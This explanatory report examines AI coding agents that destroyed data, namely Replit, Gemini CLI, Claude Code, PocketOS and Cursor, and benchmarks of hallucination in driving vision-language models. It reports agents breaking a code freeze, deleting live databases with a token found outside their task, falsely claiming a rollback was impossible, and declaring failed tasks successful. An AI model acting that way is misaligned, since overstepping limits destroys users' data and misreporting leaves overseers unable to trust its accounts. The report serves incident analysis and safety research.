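Pakhomov and colleagues had to plant these contradictions because all 72 changes that AppWorld had reported as successful had happened. With so few cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as 4%. A different error was common in their second benchmark, AgentCE-Bench, in which agents look up values and enter them in a plan. In 393 of the 1,074 runs that agents declared finished (37%), the plan contained a wrong value that the tool had confirmed. The confirmation was accurate, because the tool had saved what the agent entered.

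### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software executives' community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app on Replit, where an AI agent writes and runs code based on users' descriptions. He ordered a freeze on all changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters.

According to SaaStr, the agent "panicked" when its database queries came back empty and ran destructive commands. The app used one database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin had not expected. The commands deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,190 company profiles.

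The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried one anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote in a post quoted in ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident*. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described rolling back database changes. Lemkin also found that the agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people, according to SaaStr's *We've Now Shipped 3 Vibe Coded Apps to Production*.

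The agent's statement about the rollback was a hallucination, plausibly because it had no access to Replit's documentation. Breaking the freeze was a failure to follow instructions, and the shared database was a design fault that gave the agent access to live data. It is less clear whether a false belief led to the deletion. The model may have taken the empty results to mean that there was no data left to lose, but the claim that it panicked comes from its own explanation, in screenshots that SFist (2025) describes.

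Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for testing and live use, an easier restore function and a mode in which the agent can only plan. On 1 August, Replit (2025) announced that the agent could now read Replit's documentation. Replit now bars the agent from modifying a live database directly and lets it read only a copy. The agent can still affect the live database indirectly. When a user publishes an app, Replit copies the agent's changes to the test database's structure, including deleted tables, into the live one. Replit first flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

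### The Gemini CLI files

A few days after Lemkin's loss, Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security company Cyware, tried out Google's Gemini CLI on Windows, and he described the session in *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*. He asked the agent to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. The agent correctly reported that it could not rename the folder it was working in, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there.

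According to *Incident 1178* in the AI Incident Database, Google's agent tried to create a folder and carried on as if the command had worked when it had failed. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that does not exist can give the file that folder's name. The next file then gets the same name and replaces the first. The agent's moves reportedly overwrote all but one of the files, and its attempts to reverse them failed. Google does not appear to have announced any change in response.

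This is the clearest case of one false entry causing a loss. Each move would have been reasonable if the folder had existed. It is still uncertain whether the model hallucinated. It misread its input if the failed command returned an error message, but if the command returned nothing, the model guessed, and the tool that passed on the output is partly at fault. Gupta has since deleted his original post, according to ITPro.

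### The mirror that led to live files

A similar loss occurred in September 2026. A developer who analyses historical stock-option data had told Anthropic's Claude Code to copy some files, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), which draws on the developer's Reddit post, reports that the first ten tasks went well. The eleventh was to rebuild a test copy called the mirror, which contained 614 folders that were really pointers to the developer's working files.

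While clearing out the mirror, the agent treated the pointers as ordinary folders and followed them. It deleted about 55,550 files, but only about 7,300 were meant to be deleted. The other 48,218 were live files. The deletion took 103 seconds (TechRadar, *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*). The agent also deleted the saved file contents and history in the project's Git repository, so Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore the files.

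The agent clearly made a false assumption, but an ordinary mistake in choosing the deletion command may have contributed. Some deletion commands follow pointers and others do not, and people choose the wrong one too. The public account does not show whether the agent had seen that the folders were pointers before it chose the command.

### Failures with other causes

Many agents that do damage have the facts right. In one report from a user of the coding tool Cursor, *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, the agent was trying to delete an empty folder. An ordinary bug, badly nested quotation marks, shortened the command so that it applied to the whole drive and deleted about 200 GB.

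The startup PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its live database in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the database and its backups with a single request to the hosting company Railway (*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) reports that the agent was working in a test environment when a login failed, and that it found an access token in an unrelated file. The agent may have guessed wrongly about what its request would delete, but the token allowed it to delete live data whatever it assumed.

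| Incident | False belief or report | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Rollback is impossible | Ignored freeze; one database for testing and live data |
| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | The new folder exists | Possibly no error message; moves that overwrite files |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Possibly a wrong guess about what the request would delete | A powerful token in an unrelated file; backups deleted with the database |
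| Claude Code, September 2026 | The pointers are ordinary folders | Possibly a command that follows pointers; access to live files |
| Cursor on Windows | None apparent | Faulty quotation marks; commands that ran without approval |

In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the data security company Cyera counted 188 cases of agents doing damage with no attacker involved. The table suggests that this count of damage cannot be used as a count of hallucinations.

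### The agent's own account

After a failure, people often ask the agent what went wrong. The model generates its answer from the same record that led to the error, and it has no separate log of why it chose each command. A question that assumes the agent was at fault may also make an admission of fault the most likely reply.

Gemini CLI apologised to Gupta for sending his files to "an unknown location", but according to the incident record it had overwritten nearly all of them. A reader in *Another AI fail* objected that the agent's explanation made no sense, because moving files to a missing folder should produce an error. Some move commands do produce one, which is another reason to check the command's output rather than rely on the agent's apology. Replit's agent did worse, because its false report could have persuaded Lemkin to abandon data he could still recover.

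*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with the state of the database in 9,876 simulated customer-service tasks. The agents, from eight model families, failed 1,730 of them. In the airline and retail tasks, they claimed success in nearly half of their failures. Across all the tasks, the share of failures they reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to argue in its written reasoning that an action must have worked instead of checking.

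In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the system, agents falsely claimed success in only 3% of failures. The customer's ability to check may explain the low rate, but telecom was the only domain with this feature, and it also differed from the other domains in other respects.

Most claims of success are still true, because most tasks succeed. If every successful agent in Advani's data claimed success, about 7% of all such claims were false. False claims are a problem because they read much like true ones.

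Having a second model read the transcript helped little. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, none of five judge models scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, even with the full task specification. They tended to treat confident language as proof. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When it flagged a tenth of the conversations, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, but half of the classifier's flags were wrong. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

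An agent's report can still be useful as an alarm. In September, Claude Code told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something. But an investigator needs the command history, the database logs and the disk to learn what happened and what can be recovered.

### Checks, permissions and backups

According to dev.ua's *I have completely and catastrophically failed you*, Gupta blamed the failure on Gemini CLI's lack of a "read after write" check, which verifies the result of each change before the agent continues. Listing the new folder would have taken one command and shown that it did not exist. The tool should run the check automatically, because a model that overlooks an error message may also skip a check.

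In the AppWorld experiment, replacing a false success message with a true error message after a failed change raised task completion from 28% to 45%. AppWorld's record of no unnoticed failures is consistent with a rate of at most 4%. Even at that rate, I roughly estimate that a check that corrected the message would add only about 0.7 percentage points to overall completion. The case for the check therefore rests on preventing rare, large losses.

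Reading back the result does not catch every error. In the 393 AgentCE-Bench runs with a confirmed wrong value, it would have shown the value the agent had entered. After a deletion, it only confirms that the files are gone. Preventing the September loss called for checking where each folder led before deleting anything.

How a tool tells the agent about an error also affects how well the agent does afterward. On AgentCE-Bench, Pakhomov and colleagues added a note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value. The models then got 66% of the next few values right, compared with 51% after a note with no useful content. When the researchers instead rewrote the history as though the agent had entered the correct value, but left the wrong one in the plan, the score fell from 50% to 44%. Tools that clean up an agent's history to save space could lower accuracy in the same way.

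Separate databases and passwords for testing and live use limit the damage an agent can do when it acts on a false belief. Replit's current rule would have protected Lemkin's records however the model interpreted the empty queries. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for the test one, according to SecurityLab's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026). A password valid only for the test database would have made that mistake harmless. But separation can fail, as the PocketOS case shows. An agent that can search files may find a more powerful token, so each token should permit as little as possible.

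There is little experimental evidence on how well such limits hold. *SABER* (2026) tests whether coding agents preserve the state of realistic projects, but its sandboxes do not fully reproduce cloud permissions or company access rules.

Backups help only if the agent cannot delete them. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the request that deleted PocketOS's database also deleted the backups and caused a 30-hour outage. In September, the Git history was on the same machine as the files. Lemkin had made no backups of his own, but Replit's platform kept earlier states of the database. Neon, which supplied Replit's databases at the time, explains that its storage system can restore a database to any moment within a set period.

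The owner also has to know how to restore the data without relying on the agent. Replit's rollback currently leaves databases unchanged unless the user selects an extra option, and restoring a live database is a separate procedure. Even a working backup may be incomplete. In the July 2026 case, backups restored only part of the data.

The last common safeguard is to require a person's approval before any irreversible command. Claude Code can request permission, but some programmers give it more autonomy to save time, Fortune (2026) reports. The Cursor user who lost 200 GB had also let commands run automatically.

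Approval works best when the request shows what a command will do as well as its text. In September, a request to clear out a test folder would have looked routine, but a request to delete 55,550 files would have given the developer, who expected about 7,300, a reason to stop.

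## Where are language models used in self-driving vehicles, and has one caused a crash?

A driving system adjusts the steering and brakes many times a second, so nobody can approve each command the way a programmer can approve a coding agent's deletions. Whether a language model's false statement can cause harm on the road depends on where the model is in the system and what checks its output before the vehicle acts on it.

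### From the camera to the brakes

A conventional driving system divides the work among separate programs. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of the lanes, vehicles and people around the car. Prediction estimates where they will move in the next few seconds. Planning chooses a trajectory, and control converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands. An error in an early stage passes uncorrected into the later ones, as Jiang, Huang and colleagues point out in *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*. If perception lists a pedestrian who isn't there, the car will brake even if planning and control work correctly.

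Language models are a recent addition to self-driving vehicles, and the earliest one in the survey's comparison of driving models dates from 2023. Developers hope that a model trained on text and images from across the internet will cope better with rare situations, for example by connecting a siren with the need to give way. They use such models in three places.

| Place | What the language model produces | How a false statement could reach the brakes or steering |
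|---|---|---|
| Away from the road | Descriptions of scenes and labels for training data | Another model learns from the false labels and later drives a car |
| Adviser to a planner | A recommendation, such as stopping for a pedestrian | The planner turns the bad advice into a trajectory |
| Driver (a VLA) | The trajectory, sometimes with a written reason | The controller follows the trajectory unless another program blocks it |

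*LLM Info* (2026), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a program that labels driving recordings. It works out what the car did, picks the key moment and uses a vision-language model to identify the cause. The model may invent a cause for a real manoeuvre. If a driver slowed down for a pothole but the label gives a pedestrian as the cause, a driving model trained on many such labels could learn to react to the wrong thing.

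NVIDIA trained its largest driving model on about 3.7 million explanations, which it produced by automatic labelling with some human involvement. If, for illustration, 1% were false, the model would have learned from 37,000 false explanations. Scattered errors probably do little damage, because correct labels outnumber them. An error that the labelling model repeats in every similar scene is more dangerous, and it can end up in a car that has no language model on board.

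A language model can act as an adviser while the car is moving. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a dual-system design, in which a slow vision-language model interprets the scene and a fast planner drives. One research system, OpenDriveVLA, takes a route instruction such as "turn right at the church" and writes intermediate steps, then converts them into a trajectory. If the model mistakes another building for the church, the car may turn into the wrong street.

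The planner can reject a path that the car cannot physically follow, but the car can physically stop for an imaginary pedestrian, so the planner needs its own evidence that the road is clear to reject that advice. Rejecting the advice whenever the planner's own sensors disagree would avoid many false stops, but it would also lose the warnings about unusual hazards that the adviser was added to provide. Missed objects are less of a problem in this design, since a planner with its own perception can still avoid a cyclist the adviser left out.

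A VLA replaces most of this chain with one model. Hu and colleagues write it as

$$a_t=H(F(x))$$

Here $x$ stands for the camera images, any instructions and the car's own speed and position. $F$ is a vision-language model that combines them into an internal representation, and $H$ turns that representation into the action $a_t$ at time $t$. The action may be a list of points $(x_i,y_i)$ for the car to pass through, or a steering angle with throttle and brake settings. Some models write the action as text, which ordinary software then converts into commands, so a wrong token can produce a wrong steering command.

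NVIDIA's Alpamayo models first write an explanation of what the car should do and why. A second component then uses the same internal representation to plot the car's path over the next 6.4 seconds as 64 points. If that representation wrongly indicates that the car ahead is braking, the error could affect both the explanation and the path. In tests on city streets, the first Alpamayo model responded in 99 milliseconds, too quickly for a person in the driver's seat to read the explanation before the car acted on it. A car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres in that time.

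### What runs in cars in late 2026

NVIDIA describes the Alpamayo models as "cloud-side teacher models, not in-vehicle runtimes". The largest, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters and needs about 70 gigabytes of memory on a data-centre processor. Carmakers can use it to train a smaller "student" model that imitates it and fits on a car's computer. NVIDIA's documents don't show how many cars on the road run student models, or whether these models write explanations or only produce trajectories.

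NVIDIA's publicity is less clear about whether a language model runs in the car. In January 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a Mercedes-Benz "with Alpamayo" would be on the road within three months, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026). On the same day, NVIDIA (2026) said in a press release that the models serve as teachers "rather than running directly in-vehicle". Both statements can be true if the Mercedes uses a student model. NVIDIA also uses the name for its wider driving software, the Alpamayo Stack, so the name alone does not show that a language model steers the car.

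At Level 2 of the standard scale for automated driving, the system can steer and brake, but the driver must stay fully engaged. At Level 4, the car needs no driver under certain conditions, such as within one city. *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines* (Zurvas, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the two companies had built a driver-assistance system for city streets and were planning Level 4 limousines. Several other European companies plan robotaxis, vans or trucks on NVIDIA's platform. None of these projects was yet running as a full commercial service on public roads, according to Potter in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*.

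Other companies have disclosed less detail. Jiang and colleagues describe EMMA, a research model trained on data from Waymo's vehicles to detect objects and plan the car's motion. Waymo, which operates robotaxis in several US cities, said in December 2025 that its driving software also includes a vision-language model for interpreting unusual scenes. In China, Li Auto began supplying a driver-assistance system in 2025 that it calls a VLA, and XPeng has announced one. The British company Wayve tested a VLA on public roads in 2024. These are the companies' own descriptions, and a carmaker can call its system a VLA without saying how much the language part affects the car's trajectory.

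Tesla's cars matter most for the crash record, but it is unclear what role, if any, language models play in them. Jiang and colleagues list Tesla among companies that use one shared network for several driving tasks, such as detecting objects and predicting their motion. Such a network does not have to include a language model.

Many cars also have a voice assistant based on a language model. If the assistant invents a restaurant's opening hours, the passengers may waste a trip, but the error doesn't make the car drive less safely. The assistant's errors can affect the driving if it can pass instructions to the driving model. Alpamayo 1.5, for example, accepts written navigation guidance that influences the trajectory, so an assistant that passed on the wrong turn could change where the car goes.

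### Phantom braking

Drivers call it phantom braking when a car brakes hard for no apparent reason. *Incident 208* in the AI Incident Database records a surge in complaints about it from Tesla owners in late 2021. More than 100 owners complained to US regulators within three months, and the total soon passed 750. Some cars seemed to brake for oncoming traffic on two-lane roads.

To the driver, this looks the same as a model inventing an object. But a language model probably didn't cause the surge in complaints, which came more than a year before the first driving model in Jiang and colleagues' comparison. The surge coincided with Tesla removing radar from the Model 3 and Model Y, which left the cars without a second way to check whether something was ahead. Tesla also changed its software around the same time, so it is unclear from the timing which change was responsible. News coverage may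 also have prompted more owners to complain.

Conventional perception software can mistake a shadow or a bridge for an obstacle, even in a car with no language model. A newer car may have one, but an owner's complaint would read the same whether or not the language model caused the error. Determining the cause requires data from inside the car.

### Two cars that stopped on freeways

At about 9:25 p.m. on 6 October 2025, a 2020 Tesla Model 3 was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida. A truck tried to avoid it, clipped its rear and pushed it into a second truck. The Tesla's driver died, and the Florida Highway Patrol did not know why the car had stopped. Just after 3 a.m. on 31 October, a pickup hit another 2020 Model 3 that had stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona. That driver died too. Local news reports mentioned no driver-assistance system in either case.

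Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, linked both deaths to reports that Tesla had filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. Its articles on the deaths are Lambert's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* (2026), on the Florida case, and *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (2026), on the Arizona case. The public versions of the reports omit names but give the city, month, time, type of road and model of car. Lambert compared these details with police statements and local news, as described in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (2026). The matches are inferences, but a fatal crash involving a stationary 2020 Model 3 is unusual enough to make them convincing.

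In both reports, Tesla listed its driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged" and the car's speed as 0 mph. In the Arizona report, it also listed the weather as clear and the road conditions as normal. Tesla said it had data from the cars, including from their event data recorders. It redacted the description of the crash, the software version and whether the system was designed for that road, so readers cannot tell whether the car was using Tesla's older system, Autopilot, or its more capable one, Full Self-Driving (FSD).

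The reports establish only that one of the two systems was active at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash, which is enough for a system to count as engaged under NHTSA's rules. A car can brake from freeway speed to a standstill in well under 30 seconds, so a driver could have taken over and stopped within that period. Electrek's headlines go further and say that the drivers were using one of the systems, while TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* is more careful.

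If the system did stop the cars, it may have reacted to an obstacle that did not exist, to a driver who did not respond to warnings, or to a fault it had detected. Only the first would resemble a hallucination, and even then the false detection could have come from ordinary perception software rather than a language model. The public reports don't contain enough detail to determine which explanation is correct.

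Further cases have the same gap. In October 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) described another fatal crash whose details Tesla had redacted. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported on three more.

### What US crash reports record

Companies file these reports under a standing order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), requires a company to report a crash within five days of learning of it if the system was engaged and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. The rules are stricter for systems at Level 3 and above, and also cover crashes in which a vehicle is towed and some that cause only minor damage.

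The order counts a car as involved if its braking contributed to a crash between other vehicles. It does not cover phantom braking that leads to no collision. Commenters asked for reports of near misses, but NHTSA declined because of the extra work for companies. At Level 2, phantom braking that causes only a dented bumper also goes unreported. The reports therefore omit most of the events needed to measure how often cars brake for no reason.

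The fields mentioned in the order cover the vehicle, its movement before the crash, the status of the system, the damage and the injuries. None covers what the software detected or why it acted. A company could explain this in the written description, but it has only five days and may not know the cause by then. The description is also one of three fields that a company may ask NHTSA to keep confidential, along with the software version and whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for.

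Tesla redacts the description in 99.9% of its crash reports, according to Lambert, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. Tesla accounts for about 85% of all reports on Level 2 systems, or nearly 4,000 crashes, so the public cannot read what happened in most of the reported crashes. Tesla's large share does not show that its system is more dangerous, because Tesla owners probably drive more miles with driver assistance than other owners do, and NHTSA does not collect mileage in these reports.

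NHTSA receives the unredacted reports, so it may know much more than the public. But its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the reports as an early warning that helps NHTSA decide which crashes to investigate. NHTSA expects about 3,700 new Level 2 reports a year and does not require independent verification of them, though it can ask for more data when it investigates. It also found that companies had sometimes confused Level 2 systems with more automated ones, so even the basic categories have been unreliable.

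In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Consumer Reports accepts that companies may need to protect trade secrets but objects to redacted crash descriptions, because researchers use those descriptions to learn how crashes happen. NHTSA replied that federal law prevents it from releasing confidential business information, and that it would keep reviewing what companies label as confidential. The Dutch regulator, which approved Tesla's FSD Supervised in April 2026, sealed its safety review at the company's request, as Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*.

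### What would show that a hallucination caused a crash?

No regulator, investigator or company has publicly attributed any of the crashes described here to a language model's hallucination. This is weak evidence that such crashes don't happen, because the public would not know if one of the redacted reports described a hallucination.

Investigators can learn a lot about a crash from the car's data. After a fatal crash in Texas, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major transport accidents, reported that the driver had overridden the Tesla's self-driving mode, according to Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *NTSB Says Tesla Driver Fully Accelerated Before Deadly Crash* (2026). The board's investigation was still open, but the finding already ruled out the possibility that the software alone drove the car into the crash.

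Pedal and steering data can show who was in control, but finding out what a model got wrong is harder because it requires records from several parts of the driving system.

| Question | What a public US report contains | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Was a language model running? | The software version, unless redacted | A list of the models in use and their versions |
| What was in front of the car? | At most the company's description | Saved camera images and other sensor data |
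| What did the model output? | At most the company's description | Its text, detections and trajectories, with exact times |
| Why did the car act on it? | At most the company's description | The planner's options and the results of any safety checks |
| Did the driver intervene? | Whether the system was engaged in the last 30 seconds | A timed record of the pedals, steering and system status |

With these records, investigators could compare the model's output with the camera images. If the model reported a pedestrian and the images show an empty road, it hallucinated. Investigators would still have to show that the error caused the stop, because the planner might have braked for another reason. They could test this by rerunning the same software on the saved data without the false report. If the planner no longer brakes, the report was probably the cause. If the model chooses among possible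 trajectories at random, they would need to repeat the test many times or have a record of the random choices it made that day.

This works best for an adviser, because its recommendation is a separate message that investigators can remove. It is harder for a VLA that produces only a trajectory, because investigators could see from the trajectory that the software had planned a stop, but not why.

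Errors from training are even harder to trace. If a student model brakes because its teacher mislabelled thousands of similar scenes, the car's records will show the braking but not the labelling errors that caused it. Investigators would also need the teacher's training data, which may belong to another company. NVIDIA, for instance, publishes a sample of its driving data but keeps the data it used to train Alpamayo private.

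## How often do driving models report things that are not there?

Public crash reports don't include what a driving model detected, so the evidence on hallucination comes from tests on recorded, labeled scenes. Researchers show a vision-language model (VLM) a camera image, ask a question about it, and compare the reply with the scene's labels. Many of these tests use images from nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore, or BDD100K, recorded in the United States.

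### How the tests work

A model can correctly answer a plain question such as "Is there a pedestrian ahead?" without getting the answer from the image. To test whether it used the image, researchers change one thing at a time.

| Test | What changes | Score | What a model that looks should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | Nothing | Share of answers that are right (accuracy) | Answer correctly |
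| No image | A black or blank picture replaces the scene | Accuracy, compared with the plain question | Decline, or do no better than guessing |
| Degraded image | Fog, blur or dirt hides part of the scene | Fall in accuracy | Become less confident as it becomes less accurate |
| Changed weather | Software adds fog, rain or snow to a clear scene | Share of answers that change | Change only the answers that depend on the weather |
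| Rewording | The same question in other words | Share of answers that stay the same | Keep its answer |
| Negation | The question asks whether something is *not* there | Accuracy on the negated question | Reverse its answer |
| Missing evidence | The model no longer gets the images it needs | Share of questions it answers anyway | Abstain |

Some studies also publish a "hallucination rate", but they count different things. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) takes the kinds of object that a model names and averages the share that are absent over $N$ images:

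$$\text{HR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\text{kinds named but absent in image } i}{\text{kinds named in image } i}$$

It scores omissions separately, as the share of images in which the model leaves out at least one safety-critical kind of object, such as pedestrians. *RoadscapesQA* (2026) divides the number of hallucinated responses by the total number of responses. If a model names five kinds of object in every image and always invents one of them, 20% of the kinds it names are invented, but the share of responses counted as hallucinated could reach 100%.

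Counting only kinds of object also misses some errors. If a model reports three cars on a road with one car, the two extra cars are not counted as errors because a car is present. Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* by having models list each object as many times as it appears. They compare the lists with their own hand-made labels for 1,000 images.

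### Scoring well without looking

Suppose a test uses 1,000 scenes to measure how well models predict whether a car will go straight, turn left or turn right. The correct answer is "Going Ahead" in 786 of them. A program that always answers "Going Ahead" scores 78.6% but gets all 214 turns wrong. A model that uses the images and gets 75% of each kind right scores 75%, so it ranks lower even though only it can recognise a turn.

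The program still scores 78.6% without the images, which shows that it does not use them. When accuracy is averaged across the three answers, the program scores 33%, which is no better than chance, while the model scores 75%.

Xie, Kong and colleagues found in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* that "Going Ahead" was the answer to 78.6% of the questions about the car's next movement in DriveLM, a widely used set of driving questions. A model could therefore get most of them right by always giving that answer. Tests of planned paths can have the same flaw. According to *VLGA* (2026), software can get a low path error on nuScenes by extrapolating the car's current motion, without understanding the scene.

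### DriveBench

Xie and colleagues built a more balanced test called DriveBench, presented at the ICCV computer vision conference in 2025. They resampled DriveLM's questions to even out the answers and removed cases that confuse even people. The test has 20,498 questions and 19,200 images. They tested 12 models under 17 conditions: clean images, 15 kinds of degraded images, and text with no visible scene.

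The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice perception questions, such as whether a particular car is going straight or turning.

| | With the image | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

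For four of the seven models, the image made almost no difference to the score. They still had some basis for guessing, because the questions give the camera that captured the object and its position in the picture. An object in the middle of the front camera's view is probably a car going straight on.

Qwen2-VL 72B and Phi-3 scored below the 33% expected from random guessing among three options, probably because they often declined to choose. Declining is the right response to a black picture, yet these two models ranked last on accuracy.

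Degraded images made people much less accurate but hardly affected most models. When the question mentioned the degradation, for example as "the snowy day", GPT-4o's accuracy fell in 14 of the 15 conditions, and some models began to reply that they could not determine the answer. Xie and colleagues conclude that models detect when an image is poor but report this only when prompted. The wording alone may have made the models more cautious, but a separate test supports part of the conclusion. LLaVA-1.5 was fairly good at identifying weather effects and motion blur when asked, but it still answered "Going Ahead" whatever the image showed.

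How well a model does without an image also depends on the questions. In *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), LLaVA-1.6-7B's accuracy changed by no more than about two points when researchers blurred or removed the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) used questions written to prevent guessing from the text, and removing the image cut the accuracy of six open models to roughly 1–9%.

### Weather, wording and position

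In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) asked six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters 26,788 yes-or-no questions about 520 images from BDD100K and the nuScenes scenes in DriveLM. They used fixed rules to derive the correct answers from existing labels, so some answers counted as errors may reflect a debatable rule, such as one about when to use headlights.

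PaliGemma and SmolVLM both answered 66.7% of the bad-weather questions correctly, but they made different mistakes. PaliGemma was about equally accurate whether the correct answer was yes or no. SmolVLM got 86% of the "no" questions right but only 44% of the "yes" questions, so it would miss many hazards. Moondream had the opposite bias. It wrongly answered yes to more than half of the "no" questions, so on a road it would frequently warn about hazards that don't exist.

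Overall accuracy can be misleading on the part of the test that covers prediction, planning and spatial questions, such as whether a vehicle is to the left. The six models scored between 36% and 79%, but the published scores imply that the correct answer was "yes" only about a quarter of the time. A program that always answered "no" would therefore score about 75%, higher than five of the models. Even the best model, Qwen2.5-VL, got only 51% of the questions whose correct answer was "yes" right.

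When a blank image replaced the scene, the models often gave confident driving recommendations instead of a warning that the scene was not visible. Gangisetty and colleagues describe the models' performance without images as strong. Even with the real image, some explanations cited wet roads or blocked views that were not there.

Adding fog, rain or snow to a clear scene changed between 13% (Moondream) and 39% (PaliGemma) of a model's answers. These figures include both right and wrong changes. Fog should change an answer about headlights, for example, but not one about whether a bus is ahead. Gangisetty and colleagues take a low figure as a sign that a model is not using the image, but three models were more accurate than PaliGemma despite changing their answers less often.

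All six models did better at night than on clear days. Moondream, for example, scored 80% at night and 37% in clear daylight. Precautions such as headlights are usually right at night, so a model that recommends them regardless of the scene will be right much more often at night than on a clear day.

Rewording left 79–87% of answers to weather questions unchanged, but only 55–61% of answers to nuScenes questions. Negation caused more trouble. Five models got 37–52% of negated weather questions right and Qwen2.5-VL got 73%, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that overlooked the word "not" would get a negated question right exactly when it had got the original wrong. Moondream, which got 60% of the original questions right, would then score 40%, close to its actual 37%. InternVL3 would drop from 76% to 24%, but it scored 52%, so it must take account of the negation at least some of the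 time.

### Do models know when they cannot see enough?

A wrong answer does less harm if the model signals that it is unsure. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested this on five models, including NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5. They added glare, fog, motion blur or lens obstructions to the images. No model lost more than about two percentage points of accuracy on questions from French driving theory tests. The losses were larger on nuScenes questions about objects and their positions, where Alpamayo's accuracy fell from 50% to between 44% and 47%, and glare cut Qwen3.5-9B's from 42% to 30%.

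Qwen remained about as confident when glare made it less accurate. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 50 to 63 points, which implies a confidence of about 92% with and without glare if the model was overconfident throughout. On clean nuScenes images, a measure of Alpamayo's uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance (0.52, where chance is 0.5). A planner that ignored Alpamayo's least certain answers would therefore discard nearly the same share of its right answers as of its wrong ones.

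Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026) tested abstention more directly in *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. Each question comes in two versions, one with all the images needed to answer it and one with some of those images removed and the rest unchanged. For example, a model may need several frames to tell whether a car is moving. If it gets too few, the car is still visible, but the correct response is to abstain.

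| Model | Right answer with enough evidence | Answered without enough evidence | Right on both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 67.3% | 30.4% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 54.8% | 50.7% | 17.4% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 55.4% | 55.9% | 13.7% |
| Molmo2-ER | 53.6% | 59.0% | 14.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 39.5% | 70.6% | 8.6% |

An answer that the images do not support is a hallucination even if it happens to be true. By that standard, these open models hallucinated on 30% to 71% of the questions they should have declined to answer.

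Qwen3-VL both answered correctly when given enough frames and abstained when not on 17% of questions. If its accuracy and abstention were unrelated, this figure would have been about 27%, so the questions it answered correctly tended to be the same ones it also answered without evidence. The pattern was clearest for questions about motion, where it got 83% right with enough frames but handled both versions correctly only 1% of the time.

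Some of these unsupported answers may be sensible guesses. A person who sees one picture of a car in a parking bay would also say that it is parked, and the study has no human results for comparison. The models were also sometimes too cautious, declining 7–17% of the questions for which they had enough evidence. Further training on such pairs cut Gemma's unsupported answers to 0.4%, though the test scenes came from the same dataset.

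### From a wrong report to a wrong decision

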